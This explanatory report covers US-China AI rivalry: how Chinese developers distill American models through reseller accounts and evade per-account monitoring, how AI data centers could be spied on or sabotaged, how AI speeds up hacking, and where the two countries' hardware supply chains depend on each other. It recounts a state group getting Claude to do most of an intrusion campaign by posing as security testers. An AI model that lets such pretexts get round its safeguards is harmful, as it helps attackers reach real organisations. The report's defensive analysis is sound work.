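A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side stands to benefit if its account is believed. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

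### What copying transfers

Measuring the gain directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, once with American models' outputs and once without. CNAS points out that no outsider has the data to do this, and that a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The evidence comes instead from smaller models, and from models whose owners allow others to train on their outputs.

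DeepSeek ran one such test by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's reasoning. Epoch AI collected the scores below, which are for a high-school mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
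| Qwen student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher. The smallest did well on the easier mathematics but did not acquire most of the teacher's skill at AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four choices, it did only somewhat better than guessing. Conditions for copying were favorable, because R1 shows all its reasoning, while the leading American companies hide much of their models' reasoning.

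*The Distillation Game* (2026) used commercial American models as teachers for a small Llama model. The Llama model scored under 1% on grade-school word problems before training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on the teachers' reasoning. On harder problems, training on answers alone brought it to 11.3%, and adding the reasoning raised that only to between 12% and 16%, so the reasoning did not make the small model good at hard mathematics. Some of the gain on grade-school problems may have come from learning to set out an answer properly, since under 1% is very low even for a small model, but the reasoning still helped a lot.

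Agents that carry out long tasks are closer to what the Chinese companies now want. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) let small models query a closed teacher model while they practiced, then trained them to work without it. The small models gained roughly 4 to 10 percentage points on two outside tests of programming and computer work. In the main experiment, the full method scored 7.7 points higher than a version in which the small model learned from its own successes. That difference is a fair measure of how much the teacher's advice added in this case, and it is a useful but not transformative gain.

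Reinforcement learning limits how much a developer can gain by copying. A model learns from its own attempts, so the developer has to generate them itself, which Lambert says takes most of the computing. Another practitioner, at the American company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large improvements come from reinforcement learning. The writer says Zyphra distills too, because hiring human experts to write the same material is slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning can still depend partly on distillation, since an American model can write the practice problems or grade the attempts.

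Epoch AI estimates a several-fold saving after allowing for these limits, but calls the evidence patchy. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill. A student model may also do well on the tests its developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, which would make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are.

The effect also varies among companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* observes that independent developers rely on distillation because they are short of good data, while developers within large technology companies can use data from their parent companies' other businesses. Better American defenses would therefore hurt Moonshot or Z.ai more than Alibaba. The anonymous claim that such defenses helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is consistent with this, though it is a single report. Fedasiuk expects that ending the distillation campaigns would slow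 Chinese progress but not stop it.

### Why the campaigns are hard to catch

Chinese developers often buy access to American models from resellers that the advisory calls "transfer stations". A reseller holds many accounts with American companies and passes its customers' requests through them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Resellers also serve ordinary customers who want help with coding or translation, so requests meant for distillation are mixed with theirs.

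Each account may look unremarkable. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The campaign shows up only when someone compares many accounts and notices thousands of variations on the same request. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that most defenses now in use analyze one account at a time. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) instead describes a detector that compares the combined traffic of many users with earlier traffic known to be harmless. This may reveal a campaign, but the company still has to work out which customers belong to it.

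A developer can also spread its requests over several American companies, so that each sees only some of them. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share users' inputs with the companies that made the models. CNAS adds that companies are slower to warn each other because of uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law.

### What defenses cost honest users

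The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious behavior, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, because distillers used these most often. As a result, real students and researchers now have to do more to prove they are legitimate.

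Altering answers is riskier, because a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. If a company had 10 million honest accounts and its detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand, 10,000 customers would get deliberately altered answers.

Researchers are looking for changes to a model's outputs that harm a student model trained on them more than they harm a reader. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) has a teacher model write good reasoning, then rewrites it to be less useful for training. Students trained on the rewritten version got worse, while telling the teacher to produce unhelpful reasoning left students within 3% of their usual accuracy. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the teacher's writing style and measures how much accuracy both the teacher and the students lose. A company would need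 that comparison before trying the method on customers. Distillers are adapting too. According to CyberInsider, the agencies describe Chinese quality checks designed to spot answers that a provider has degraded.

Hiding the reasoning altogether is simpler, and Google did this with Gemini, but researchers working in the open who had been building on Gemini's visible reasoning lost access to it too. Showing summaries of the reasoning is a compromise, though *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learn something from them. The surest defense is to keep the best model off the market, but then no paying customer can use it. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling API access soon.

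## How exposed are AI data centers to spying and sabotage?

A capable state could probably spy on most AI data centers or disable one. Specialists who have studied the question broadly agree, but many of their sources are anonymous. Nobody has published proof that China has damaged an AI data center. The best-documented Chinese intrusions are into the power, water and telephone networks that data centers rely on. In 2026, AI made some kinds of break-in much cheaper.

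### What sets an AI data center apart

An ordinary data center runs thousands of separate jobs, such as websites and payroll systems, and if one server fails, another can take over its work. Training a large model is a single job spread across tens of thousands of chips. The chips must constantly exchange results over very fast internal networks, so a fault in one place can stop the whole job. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, reports that hardware in these buildings fails every day and sometimes every hour. One failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks.

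Operators usually protect against breakdowns during training by regularly saving the state of the unfinished model, so that they can resume from the last copy. Each copy contains the weights, so a thief has more files to look for, often in the same building.

Packing so many chips together also produces a great deal of heat, and the chips cannot run for long without cooling. A cooling failure can even destroy equipment, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. *Securing the Stack* also describes how attackers who controlled the scheduling of work at a single large site could make its power use jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which might cause failures elsewhere on the grid.

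### Where the warnings come from

The most alarming study is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. It draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists and a visit to a large data center with former special forces soldiers. It concludes that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. Company insiders also told Harris and Harris, in an earlier investigation, that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. The study names almost none of its sources, and many details are blacked out to avoid helping attackers. No public evidence has confirmed the claim about weights.

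*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a more restrained report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It concludes that the data centers now being built are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states. IAPS thinks the industry particularly neglects the risk that attackers will read secrets from the signals hardware gives off, tamper with equipment before delivery, or move stolen model weights out of the building. Several suppliers share responsibility for stopping such attacks, so each can leave the job to the others. IAPS also expects companies to spend too little on prevention, because each bears only part of the harm from a breach, and the rest falls on its competitors and the country.

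The threats differ a good deal in how well anyone has documented them.

| Threat | Who could do it | What it could yield | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | States and criminals | Weights, data, control of machines | Strong for utilities and phone companies, thin for AI data centers |
| Insiders | Staff and contractors, alone or working for a state | Secrets, damage, a way in for others | Court cases over trade secrets, none over a leading model's weights |
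| Leaked signals | Mainly states | Encryption keys, a model's design | Demonstrations on a small scale |
| Tampering before delivery | States with a hold on a supplier | Lasting hidden access, or a way to cause a failure | Good for software, disputed for Chinese tampering with servers |
| Shared buildings | A neighboring tenant or a contractor | Physical access, some data | Plausible, but no known case |
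| Physical damage | States and extremists | Months of lost computing | Confirmed in war; the claims about cheap sabotage come from anonymous sources |

### Network intruders and insiders

An intruder can get in through a stolen employee login, a flaw in a supplier's software or the gateway that receives customers' requests. One of the most useful targets inside is the baseboard management controller, a small chip on a server's main circuit board that lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely, even when it is off. Ordinary security software runs on the operating system and can miss malicious code on this chip. Such code can also survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson cite known flaws that gave attackers full remote access to these chips.

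A spy would use such access to reach the weights. A saboteur might prefer to slow a rival down without causing visible damage. Chips sometimes return wrong answers because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. Researchers have shown that an attacker can also make a model much less accurate by corrupting an AI chip's memory. An operator whose training run went wrong might therefore find it hard to tell sabotage from defective chips.

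An attacker who controls a utility could stop a data center by cutting off its electricity or water, without entering the center's own network. Large sites have backup generators, but those do not replace a lost water supply. Chinese state hackers have shown the patience for this kind of attack. In February 2024, CISA reported that a group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American communications, energy, transportation and water networks for at least five years. The group wanted to be able to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI counted about 200 affected organizations, according to American Security Project. One was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers stayed in the network for ten months.

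Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone and internet companies. The FBI and CISA said in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers also copied information that law enforcement agencies had requested under court orders. Security at telephone companies matters for AI because some developers now train one model across several sites joined by long-distance cables. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept or alter the traffic on such links.

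Both campaigns are good evidence of what Chinese hackers can do, but weaker evidence of how exposed AI data centers are. Nobody has shown that either group reached a model's weights, and a small-town utility is much easier to break into than a rich cloud company.

An insider already has access that an outside hacker may spend months trying to get. The Google engineer Linwei Ding, for instance, copied documents that his job allowed him to read. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches were five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders, though such counts may include honest mistakes. No general federal rule requires background checks on people who work in AI data centers, though cloud sites that host federal systems have to follow stricter rules.

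Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders too, since companies let them act on their own inside the network. Someone who takes over an agent gets whatever permissions the company gave it, and the agent's activity may look like normal work.

### Leaked signals and altered hardware

A chip's power use and radio emissions change slightly with the calculation it is doing, so someone who measures them can sometimes work out what the chip is processing. Signals like these are called side channels. Harris and Harris watched a live demonstration in which attackers reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model using only the power consumption of the hardware running it. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, lists other side channels, such as the sound of a processor or the power its fans draw. Some depend only on how long a calculation takes, and the chipmaker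 AMD disclosed four processor flaws of that kind in July 2025.

Side channels usually carry very little information. At 1,000 bits per second, for example, one would leak a common 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second but take about 500 years to leak 2 terabytes of weights. The main danger is therefore that a spy obtains a key this way and uses it to decrypt a copy of the weights stolen by another route. Harris and Harris think some states may be able to extract weights directly "under certain conditions", but they redacted their reasons, so outsiders can't assess the claim.

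IAPS thinks today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against side channels. Their makers keep the designs secret, so independent researchers have a hard time looking for leaks, and the shortage of published attacks on the best AI chips is not very reassuring. Operators also can't easily fix the problem later, because some standard defenses, such as shielding and a minimum distance between air ducts and sensitive equipment, have to be part of the building's design.

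Tampering with equipment before delivery could give a spy access for as long as the equipment lasts. Harris and Harris worry particularly about management controllers, because one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of them. A hidden flaw in its products would reach a large part of the industry. They consider ASPEED a likely target for Chinese intelligence but give no example of anyone tampering with its chips. American data centers also depend on Chinese electrical parts, which gives China a more direct opportunity to tamper.

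Attackers have tampered with AI software. In December 2022 someone slipped a malicious component into PyTorch, a free toolkit that many AI developers use, as Guo and Tomlinson recount. The evidence of Chinese tampering with servers is much weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny spy chips on circuit boards made by the server maker Supermicro. Lee lists this as an established incident, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards.

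Tampering with equipment before it reaches the buyer works, and the clearest examples come from countries other than China. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described the NSA intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and adding surveillance implants. In September 2024, Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah. No AI company is close to controlling every component from the mine to final installation, which a former intelligence official told Harris and Harris was the only guaranteed defense.

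### The tenant next door

Many companies rent space for their servers in a building that someone else runs, an arrangement called colocation. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, point out that an American company's servers may stand inches from those of a Chinese tenant, which must obey China's intelligence laws. Landlords rarely say who else is renting. Maintenance workers, often on short local contracts, frequently swap equipment. Someone with regular access could hide a listening device near a rival's rack or replace a part with an altered one.

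Cloud companies also sometimes divide one AI chip among several customers. If the system does not properly clear the chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read data left by the previous one.

Shah and Feldman do not name a case in which a Chinese tenant tampered with an American neighbor's equipment. Their figures also suggest that the danger is limited. Colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, so most computing happens elsewhere, much of it in buildings that one company runs for itself. The copies of models that American companies place overseas to serve foreign customers are more exposed, and a copy stolen in Kuala Lumpur would be as useful to a thief as one stolen in Texas. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on data centers in Southeast Asia, where American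 companies are also looking for space and very little is available to rent. American spies could also use shared buildings to watch Chinese companies.

### Physical damage

The Gladstone report is best known for the claim that an attack costing less than $20,000 could shut a $2 billion data center for six months or more. That claim combines statements from two unnamed people. A special forces operator estimated the cost of destroying a key component, assuming the attacker already had the necessary parts. The data center's head of security, asked how long recovery would take, replied, "A year? Six months at least." Nobody tested the attack. The published version leaves out the component and the method, so other engineers cannot check the estimate.

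Even if the attack cost far more than estimated, it would still cost much less than the damage it caused. If the equipment has a useful life of five years, leaving it idle for six months wastes about $200 million of its value, or 10,000 times the supposed cost of the attack. Replacement is slow because many critical components have waiting lists of several years. But Harris and Harris say that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack. They visited in November 2024, so some operators may have made those changes by now.

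Later writers have tended to drop the caveats. For example, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) lists the $20,000 attack among the vulnerabilities that the Gladstone report "documents", without mentioning that the price came from one person.

The brothers told Time magazine about two other attacks, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. In one, someone stole intellectual property from a big American company's AI data center. In the other, an attack on a single component failed but could have taken a site offline for months. Both accounts came from officials and data center operators whom the brothers did not name. OpenAI said that the report's claims about the company's security appeared outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw a "bad offense / defense mismatch" between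 Chinese attackers and American AI companies.

Iranian drones struck three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026, which shows that states regard data centers as targets in wartime. The American Security Project thinks Americans are more likely than foreign agents to physically attack a data center in the United States. It reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at equipment outside some sites. Investigators might suspect such groups of an attack that a foreign saboteur carried out.

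### How AI changes the cost of breaking in

Breaking into a data center over a network mostly takes skilled labor, which AI is making cheaper, but planting a device or bribing a technician still takes someone on site.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. The hackers disguised the operation as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. Claude also produced false information, such as login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. This account comes largely from Anthropic, which did not publish the technical traces that would let outsiders confirm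 it.

Lohn notes that the group used ordinary tools and techniques, but that AI could try a great many of them. This is a problem because companies rely on layers of defense, none of which has to be perfect. If each of five layers stops nine attempts out of ten, a single attempt gets through all five only once in 100,000 tries. But an attacker that can keep trying at each layer without losing its progress needs only about ten tries per layer, or 50 in all. About 45 of them will fail, and while a human hacker might give up or run out of time, an AI system will carry on unless a defender notices the failures and shuts it out.

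Models improved quickly at hacking in 2026. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and tracks the longest task that a leading model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then beat that trend too.

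One of them was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant an attack route.

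In December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the Zero Energy network without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The fastest of Astra's 12 completed runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI put the median cost at $168. At that price, attacking 1,000 similar networks would cost about $168,000, less than many companies pay one senior engineer for a year.

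Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack would be. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work. Those safeguards would hinder members of the public who might misuse the model more than a state that has stolen a model or trained its own. A setup error also gave the model more access at the start than AISI intended, and nobody knows how it would have done without that access. The third condition, probably the most important, was that no defenders were watching. The model could fail any number of times without anyone blocking it, whereas a layered defense relies on people or software to respond to failed attempts.

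OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI could not rule out that level for Astra while the model was still in preparation, and AISI thinks its own results support the rating. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, however, neither the slightly older GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category, though Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for Sol. Stealing the best-protected model weights would presumably be closer in difficulty to an Elite challenge than to breaking into an ordinary company network.

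Attacks outside the laboratory have also started to increase. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Lohn's remark in April that the risk was "more hypothetical than realized" is therefore out of date. The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting old, familiar weaknesses. It attributed the falling cost of attacks mainly to publicly available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to closed ones.

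Open-weight models will probably make such skills more widely available. If the best Chinese ones continue to trail by four to seven months, a model with hacking skills similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's could be free to download by summer 2027. However, AISI has warned that past gaps are not evidence of whether open models will repeat the biggest recent jumps.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

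Defenders can use the same models, with the advantage that they can let them inspect their own organization's code and settings, which an outsider would have to break in to see. Lohn points out that most major intrusions came from simple lapses, such as default passwords, unencrypted data and logins without a second step. An AI system could search a network for these lapses and guide staff through fixing them. It could also write safer software from the start. Events this past summer support the idea that basic precautions matter. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

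Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, nevertheless expects attackers to gain more from AI for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's computer, but a company that lets an agent change settings on its own live network could cause the outage it was trying to prevent.

Lohn worries most that software patches will help attackers. When a developer publishes a patch, anyone can compare the new version of the software with the old one to find the flaw it fixes. Customers who have not yet installed the patch are then open to attack. They often have good reasons to wait, since some machines are hard to restart and a faulty patch can crash them. Attackers have long exploited this delay, but AI lets them turn a patch into a working attack much faster. If American companies use AI to find thousands of flaws and publish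 the fixes faster than customers can install them, they could end up supplying China with "a deluge of intrusion tools".

AI data centers may be among the customers that are slow to install updates. An operator in the middle of training a model on tens of thousands of chips has a strong reason not to restart them for an update. Saved copies of the model reduce the amount of lost work, but the chips still sit idle during the restart.

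Some maintainers of widely used software have already stopped paying outsiders to report flaws because they could not handle the number of reports. Anthropic held back its full list of flaws for a similar reason. Lohn supports Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early access to its cybersecurity models. He also wants to change the usual practice of giving a software's maker 90 days before making a flaw public. Someone who reports thousands of flaws at once might have to allow more time and do more of the writing and testing of patches.

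## Where does each country's AI hardware depend on the other?

The United States and China could each seriously slow the other's construction of new AI data centers. China cannot yet make the best AI chips or the machines that print them. The United States and its allies rely on China for refined minerals, batteries and some of the electrical equipment around the chips. In 2025 each government cut off the other's access to some of these goods, and both relented within months.

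Supply chain security covers both the risk that a part stops arriving and the risk that it arrives tampered with. A cutoff mostly hurts future data centers, because the equipment in existing ones keeps working until it wears out, while tampering could stop a data center that is already running. Guarding against one risk can make the other worse. For example, a builder who refuses Chinese transformers for fear of tampering has to wait longer for transformers from other suppliers.

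### From raw materials to a running server

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and a data center needs small amounts of several. Dysprosium and terbium help the magnets in fan, pump and hard drive motors keep their strength when hot. Erbium boosts the light in long-distance fiber cables. Chipmakers coat the inside of their etching machines with yttrium compounds. The US Geological Survey estimates that China also produces about 99% of the world's raw gallium, which is used in compact, efficient power supplies.

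China's weak point in AI hardware is chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens had about three-quarters of the world market for chip design software in 2024. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and it has never sold one to China. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese factories make AI chips, but with older machines and in smaller numbers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of a machine like ASML's. It had not yet produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

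Most of the world's best chips, including those that Nvidia designs in California, are made in Taiwan. China claims the island and could blockade it, so it could exploit US dependence on these chips even though it doesn't supply them. Production of some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips began in Arizona in 2025, but at the time they still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory.

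A server also cannot run without the many cheap, simple chips that control its power and fans. These are "mature" chips, a category that made up 88% of the chips sold in 2023. The Congressional Research Service has projected that China could hold about 38% of the market for mature chips by 2030.

A data center needs transformers to reduce the voltage of the incoming electricity. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports made up about 80% of the American supply of large power transformers, and that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks, almost two and a half years. South Korea and Mexico are among the main suppliers, which limits how much the United States depends on China for these transformers.

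China has much more control over the supply of batteries, which keep servers running until the backup generators start. It makes over three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries, according to the International Energy Agency. Inverters convert the direct current from batteries and solar panels into the alternating current that the grid carries. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, shipped more than half of the world's solar inverters in 2024, though Huawei has stopped selling them in the United States.

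| Part | Who could cut it off | Who would run short | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined rare earths and gallium | China | The United States and its allies | Shortages of magnets and power parts within weeks or months |
| Batteries and inverters | China | The United States and its allies | More expensive backup power and slower construction |
| Large transformers | Several countries, with China a lesser supplier | The United States | Even longer waits for new sites |
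| Advanced AI chips and memory | The United States and its allies | China | Slower training on weaker domestic chips |
| Chipmaking machines and spare parts | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States | China | Falling output as machines wear out |
| Taiwan's chip factories | China, by blockade or war | Nearly everyone | A worldwide shortage of new AI chips |

### How each government has used its position

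The United States denied China the best chips through export controls in 2022 and 2023, and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In late May 2025 it restricted sales of chip design software to China, but lifted that restriction in early July as part of a trade deal.

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China gave the United States a reason to negotiate by requiring a license for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Ford shut a car factory in Chicago for a week in May because it was short of rare-earth magnets. Carmakers use far more magnets than data centers do, so the episode is better evidence of China's leverage over the American economy than over AI in particular.

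In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and extended the controls to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Under the new rules, Beijing would have decided case by case whether companies could use these materials to make chips with circuits of 14 nanometers or finer, which include all the leading AI chips. A machine built in the Netherlands for a factory in Taiwan might have needed China's approval if it contained even a trace of Chinese rare earths.

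Those rules never took full effect. After Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States agreed to suspend a new rule that extended its export blacklist to listed companies' subsidiaries. On November 9, 2026, a day before China's pause was due to end, China extended it by only two months, until January 10, 2027.

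China has also suspended a separate ban, its December 2024 general prohibition on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the suspension ends on January 27, 2027, and quotes a Chinese researcher who calls the extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". But China still bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users, and its April 2025 licensing rules remain in force. A company planning a data center for 2028 therefore has little assurance of supply that year, though it can stockpile metals before the suspension ends.

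Washington loosened its own controls after the truce. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, and Washington still considers sales case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. But as of April 2026, China had bought none of the chips. The Commerce Department has also tightened some rules. In June, it said that chip sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia also need a license, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senators Urge Tightening of Rules on Chip Contract Manufacturers* (2026).

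When one country cuts off supplies, the other has a reason to build its own, which makes future cutoffs less of a threat. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California and plans to open a second magnet factory in 2028. Until such projects are finished, both governments can still do a good deal of damage by cutting off supplies.

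### What investigators have found in Chinese equipment

The best-known recent warning about tampering came in May 2025, when Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. They had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries. Utilities install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating with their makers in China, and a hidden radio could bypass those firewalls. But Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, who did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had examined.

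The Federal Highway Administration later confirmed part of the story, warning in August 2025 that undocumented cellular radios had been found in some foreign-made inverters and battery systems. It advised operators of solar-powered roadside equipment to scan for the radios. It did not say which country the inverters and batteries came from.

The radios appear to be real, but their purpose is unknown. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone used one for sabotage, and the Energy Department told Reuters that the devices might not be malicious. A manufacturer might use the same circuit board in several products and neglect to list every part.

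A supplier may not need a hidden radio, because many inverters have a documented connection for software updates. In November 2024, someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, and a commercial dispute followed between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and an American seller, Sol-Ark. This incident is better evidence of the danger than the radios are, because the inverters did stop working. It also suggests that buyers who check only for hidden parts could miss the risk from documented ones.

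Electrical transformers have raised similar suspicions, though with less public evidence. In 2019 federal officials diverted a large Chinese-made transformer to a national laboratory for inspection but did not publish what they found.

### The dispute over smuggled chips

Smugglers have partly undone American chip controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes an NBC report.

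In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and that the diversion happened further down the line, among its "customers' customers' customer".

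Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang had not disclosed a relationship with one of its former executives, whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed and stopped selling to the company after sensing that Megaspeed did not want all the boxes opened. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is investigating.

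### How a chip could prove where it is

Inspecting boxes is slow, so some lawmakers want the chips to help show where they are. In the usual proposal, the manufacturer builds a different secret key into each chip. A trusted computer, for example in Singapore, sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The computer checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and measures how long the reply took. The chip does not report its own coordinates, because a smuggler could fake them.

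The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometers, so the chip is within 600 kilometers of Singapore. It could be in a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water, but not on the Chinese island of Hainan. Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

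Real signals are slower, since light loses about a third of its speed in a fiber cable and cables rarely run straight. This makes a chip look farther away than it is, never closer. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so software that disguises a computer's internet address does not help. Honest owners may still face false alarms, especially if the nearest trusted computer is far away. The method may also be too coarse near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a trusted computer in Hanoi would need an answer within about 0.9 milliseconds to be certain that a chip was not across the border.

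Someone who extracted a chip's key could use a different device, in an approved country, to respond to location checks in its place. The manufacturer has to make extracting the key difficult, and more expensive than the chip is worth. A smuggler could also keep the chip disconnected. Enforcers would then have to treat a failure to respond as suspicious, but Huang told the senators that new computers often sit in their boxes for weeks or months. Chips in those computers couldn't respond either, so someone would still have to check the warehouse in person.

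Location checks also don't stop a Chinese company from using a chip over the internet, because the chip itself doesn't move. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained at the same hearing that Chinese developers were doing this with American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

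### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where their chips go. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

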